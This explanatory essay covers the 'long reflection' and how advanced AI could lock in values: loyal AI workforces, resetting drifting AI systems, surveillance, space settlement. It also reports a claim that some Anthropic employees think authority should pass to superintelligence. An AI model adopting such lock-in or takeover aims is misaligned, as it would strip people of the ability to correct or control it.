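The AI 2040 plan gives some idea of how hard it is to restrict a technology for a long time. The plan has no world government; each country would regulate its own companies and let the others inspect its data centers. The planners estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips, but Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that they worry the agreement would collapse if it had to last for many decades. He notes that nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. Technology also gets cheaper. Once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI system, he argues, countries that distrust each other can no longer make such a deal, because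 anyone could be hiding a few machines. Preventing chips and algorithms from getting that far could require measures that look authoritarian. Interstellar probes might become just as hard to control after a few thousand years of progress.

Other participants accepted that the long reflection sounds rather dystopian, but argued that it would be worse for AI to destroy humanity, or for economic competition between copied and edited human minds to gradually strip away whatever people now value. Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* describes a world of copied minds, answered that he would prefer even an unregulated version of that world to a reflection that never ended. So the disagreement is partly about values, since he finds much to like in a future that many of his critics want to prevent.

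Another participant noticed a problem with the comparison. Ord's reflection would start only after existential security, and by then humanity would already have survived the arrival of advanced AI and probably of copied minds too. The alternative to reflecting would then be to settle the galaxies immediately, with whatever values people had when they became safe.

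## AI and the locking in of values

The commenter who noticed that problem, in a comment on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, assumed that humanity would deal with advanced AI first and reflect afterwards. But in the discussion of Wei Dai's 2026 essay *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord wrote that he had pictured the long reflection as coming before superintelligence, and thought that MacAskill had too. In the meantime, people could build "lots of narrower and safer tools," such as theorem provers. They would put off only the most radical steps, including superintelligence and the settlement of the galaxy.

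The order matters because AI might make permanent whatever values people hold when it arrives. Lock-in is a state in which some values or institutions become fixed for a very long time, perhaps forever, so a reflection that began after lock-in would come too late to change them.

### How AI could fix values

Rulers have often tried to make their rule or values permanent, so far without success. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten, but the old religion gradually came back after he died. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, trace such failures to foreign powers, the deaths of leaders, new technology and rebellion, and argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove all these causes. By AGI they mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human,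 so their argument doesn't depend on superintelligence.

The founders of an institution meant to last would begin by recording its goals exactly. Written texts leave too much out, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they would have thought about a moral problem raised by new technology. But an AI system could question the founders about a wide range of unusual cases, then work out what they would have wanted whenever a new one came up. Digital data also needn't degrade. If each copy has a 1% chance of damage before the next check, a computer that keeps five copies and goes with the majority has about a one in 100,000 chance of error, and that chance falls exponentially as copies are added. With copies stored all over the world, only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

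The institution would also need loyal staff. Today's dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or join a coup. AI systems could replace them, if developers learned how to give AI the right goals. Those goals might still drift as the systems learned about the world, so the institution could keep resetting the systems to a tested state. For hard decisions, it could start several fresh copies of the original system, describe the situation differently to each, and follow the majority's answer. Finnveden and colleagues add that an institution could preserve even an incoherent set of values by preventing progress in philosophy, which would rule out anything like a long reflection.

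Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. If most of the world's powers set it up together, it could control far more AI systems than any opponent. It could then carry out enough surveillance to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival or leaving to settle space. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

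*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse 2025) describes ways values could become fixed without a world government. A regime could save one perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its workforce with copies of it. Two countries could have AI systems enforce a treaty forever, even if both came to regret it. Religious believers could alter their own minds to make their faith much harder to lose, and do the same to their children.

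The first people to send out spacecraft might also keep whatever they reached. Accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of light speed would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. Others would struggle to intercept the probes, and a cloud of dust around a star could destroy attackers arriving at such speeds.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, so people would face many of these choices in quick succession. They quote Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis and believed that the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

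### How likely lock-in is

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that lasting lock-in is feasible. Perhaps almost nobody would want to build an institution they couldn't alter if they changed their minds. They are also less sure that AI systems would stay loyal to an institution's values than that the values could be stored or the institution defended, because they can't rule out every way an AI system's goals might drift. They are most confident about an institution that stays on Earth for millions of years and gives up economic growth and new technology. To last billions of years, an institution would have to leave Earth, and it might meet aliens powerful enough to end it.

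In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky (2021) treats lock-in as the weakest part of his argument that this century could be the most important in history. He thinks advanced AI could keep societies stable for billions of years, but competition between them might keep them changing. He writes that if nothing became permanent, billions of years of unpredictable developments would remain. A reflection that began after AI arrived could then still affect the outcome.

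Hanson complains in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that MacAskill mixes up two processes. In one, an immortal power takes over the world and stops anyone from departing from its values. In the other, nobody is in charge, and competition gradually makes the "fittest" values the most common. Preventing a takeover would keep the question of values open for a long reflection, but under competition the reflection's conclusions would last only if the people who held them could outcompete everyone else.

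MacAskill isn't confident that lock-in will happen either. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he estimates that the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes differ in value, will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of this fall to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists several, including the widespread settlement of space and the first immortal beings. On his estimate, about two thirds of the variance would remain in 2100, so a later reflection would still have much to decide.

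### What this does to the argument about delay

If there is even a moderate chance of lock-in, holding the reflection in time matters more than keeping it short. Suppose a reflection would make the future 1% better, but only if it came before values were fixed. Raising the chance that it comes in time by one percentage point would increase the expected value of the future by one part in 10,000. At Ord's rate, humanity would have to delay for half a million years to lose that share of the galaxies.

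The gain could be much larger than 1%. Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, gives MacAskill's example in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving but would achieve only 10% of its potential value if it did. Raising that 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival. By Ord's figures, that increase would also make up for a delay of a billion years.

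Lock-in strengthens the case for reflecting first, but people would have to agree to wait before anyone built AI that could lock in values, and they may have only a few years to do so. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning have convinced people in the industry that superintelligence is imminent. Ord would ideally like the reflection to last thousands of years, but AI 2040 expresses doubt that a treaty restricting AI could survive for many decades. Many people now alive would also die during a long wait, unless Ord's narrower tools were enough to cure aging.

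MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore look for the decisions that can't wait for superintelligence. If superintelligence reliably did what people intended, it could help with many problems, but it probably couldn't undo a seizure of power by the people who controlled it. The time to agree on sharing power is before anyone knows who will win the race, because each side would then prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. They also suggest an international agreement not to send settlers' probes beyond the Solar System, at least temporarily or without widespread approval. This would give people time to use superintelligence to think about what to do with the stars.

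Such agreements would themselves be a mild kind of lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good to have an institution that resisted every change except those that came from democratic votes or moral reflection. Building one would take some of the methods a dictator would use, and the institution would have to avoid becoming the permanent waiting regime Hanson fears.

### A reflection that takes only years

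AI might also make the long reflection much shorter. MacAskill (2026) argues in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* that superintelligence could do so much thinking that reflection "might not need to last very long in calendar time." He now treats the long reflection as one version of viatopia, his term for any intermediate stage from which society is likely to reach a future almost as good as possible. He thinks humanity can aim for material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe and better ways of settling arguments before it knows where it wants to end up, just as a teenager with no life plan can see that a good education will keep options open.

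He defines a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A society could meet that standard without waiting thousands of years. It might instead consist of many communities that each pursued their own ideal and let anyone leave, as the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed.

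Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, argues in *For A Deep Reflection* that AI could eventually help people make more progress in a few years than humans could make alone in 1,000. As an example of what they would need to decide, he compares two theories of population ethics. Totalism judges a population by its total welfare, while a critical-level theory adds up how far each person's welfare is above or below some threshold. A galaxy full of barely happy minds could be wonderful according to totalism and dreadful according to a critical-level theory, so settlers who chose the wrong theory could make the universe worse by filling it with people.

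If a few years of reflection are enough, the delay would put almost none of the affectable universe out of reach. Five years would lose about one billionth of it, or 15 to 20 galaxies.

AI that could do a thousand years of philosophy in a few years could also lock in people's values. If people reflect before such AI exists, as Ord intended, they will have to do it slowly, but if they wait for its help, they may be too late. A quick reflection therefore depends on agreements like those that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, which people would have to make without the wisdom that the reflection is supposed to provide.

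### Reflecting while expanding

A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* wanted moral reflection to happen alongside expansion rather than before it. Any step in a chain of reasoning may be wrong, the reader commented, so people who think for too long without testing their ideas against the world are likely to make a catastrophic mistake. Larks makes a similar case in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (2022), arguing that engineering raises the status of logical thinking, which helps moral philosophy. Ideas that help people survive also tend to spread, but Larks expects much less of this selection during a reflection with little war, capped populations and no settlement of space.

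Andrew Kao, who researches political economy and AI, suggests that space settlers reflect during the journey. It could take thousands of years or more, and if they decided that settling space was wrong, they could turn back or, in the worst case, destroy themselves.

Leaving 10,000 years earlier saves only one galaxy in 500,000, so it isn't worth doing if it makes the future worse by more than one part in 500,000 on average. Leaving early could easily do that, because settlers are very hard to recall. The table shows what would happen if a ship left at 99% of light speed and people on Earth later decided to call it back.

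| Time from launch to recall message | When the message reaches the ship | Distance from Earth by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100 years after launch | 99 light years |
| 100 years | 10,000 years after launch | 9,900 light years |
| 10,000 years | 1 million years after launch | 990,000 light years |

In the last case, the ship could have crossed the whole Milky Way and founded settlements along the way before it heard from Earth. Slower ships are easier to reach. If a ship travelled at 10% of light speed, a message sent after 10,000 years would reach it about 1,100 years later, when it was about 1,100 light years away. But the settlers would still have to choose to obey it, and a ship with only enough fuel to stop at its destination couldn't come home.

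Kao's travelers might not reflect much either. At 99% of light speed, a 10,000-year journey would last only about 1,400 years for the people on board. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the first missions needn't carry living people, just information and machinery for starting a civilization, so AI would have to do any reflecting on those ships. If independent groups left in different directions, they might never be able to coordinate again, which Finnveden and colleagues count as a form of lock-in.

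People could still experiment within the Solar System. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, which leaves a lot of room for growth there. An agreement that restricted only journeys beyond the Solar System would allow most of the engineering and variety that Larks wants to keep.

### Whether anyone knows how to reflect

In a comment on MacAskill's viatopia essay, Wei Dai doubts that more thinking, by people or by AI, would be enough. Dai argues that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that most people lack the mental capacity and the philosophical tradition to examine their values well. Dai expects AI to make this worse, or at least not to improve it enough. In Dai's view, we lack an account of the right way to do philosophy that would convince everyone.

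*The Long (Self-)Correction* lists human flaws that Dai thinks would be hard to fix even with AI's help. People are bad at philosophy and don't realize it, they treat morality partly as a competition for status, and flattery or a plausible argument can easily mislead them. Correcting these flaws would take a long time and might fail. Unlike Ord, Dai thinks humanity could reach existential security only once the correction was largely finished, because people with these flaws might end their reflection too early out of overconfidence.

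Ord agrees with much of this but is more hopeful, because humanity has made great moral progress over the last three thousand years, often when very few people were free to think about moral questions. He believes that people would eventually work out the right values if they avoided traps and had enough time. He puts the upper limit for the reflection at millions of years, since after that the loss of galaxies would become appreciable.

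Faster reflection helps only if the method is sound. One reader of Dai's essay compared reflection to factoring a number more than 600 digits long. Someone could run the best available program for a century, find only the factors 2 and 7, and wrongly conclude that the rest was prime. Another replied that a number has the same factors whatever the method, whereas on some views of ethics, the right values are the ones that a good process of reflection produces. Even on those views, people might reach different values depending on the order in which they met the arguments.

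AI may not bring people to agreement either. Brobin reports that MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people with different starting points and different ideas of how to reflect could reach different conclusions even if superintelligence helped them all. Others might refuse to reflect because they wouldn't want to act on the answer. The societies that most need reflection would then be least likely to attempt it. A dictator certain of a cruel ideology would see no reason to start, while a society willing to spend years questioning its values has probably already avoided the worst mistakes. If so, a plan for reflection would do less good than the size of possible moral errors suggests.

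AI company leaders are already arguing about how much to leave to AI. In November 2026, Mills reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also reported that Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman had spoken out against giving up human control. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will and distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, and that Axios stood by its report.
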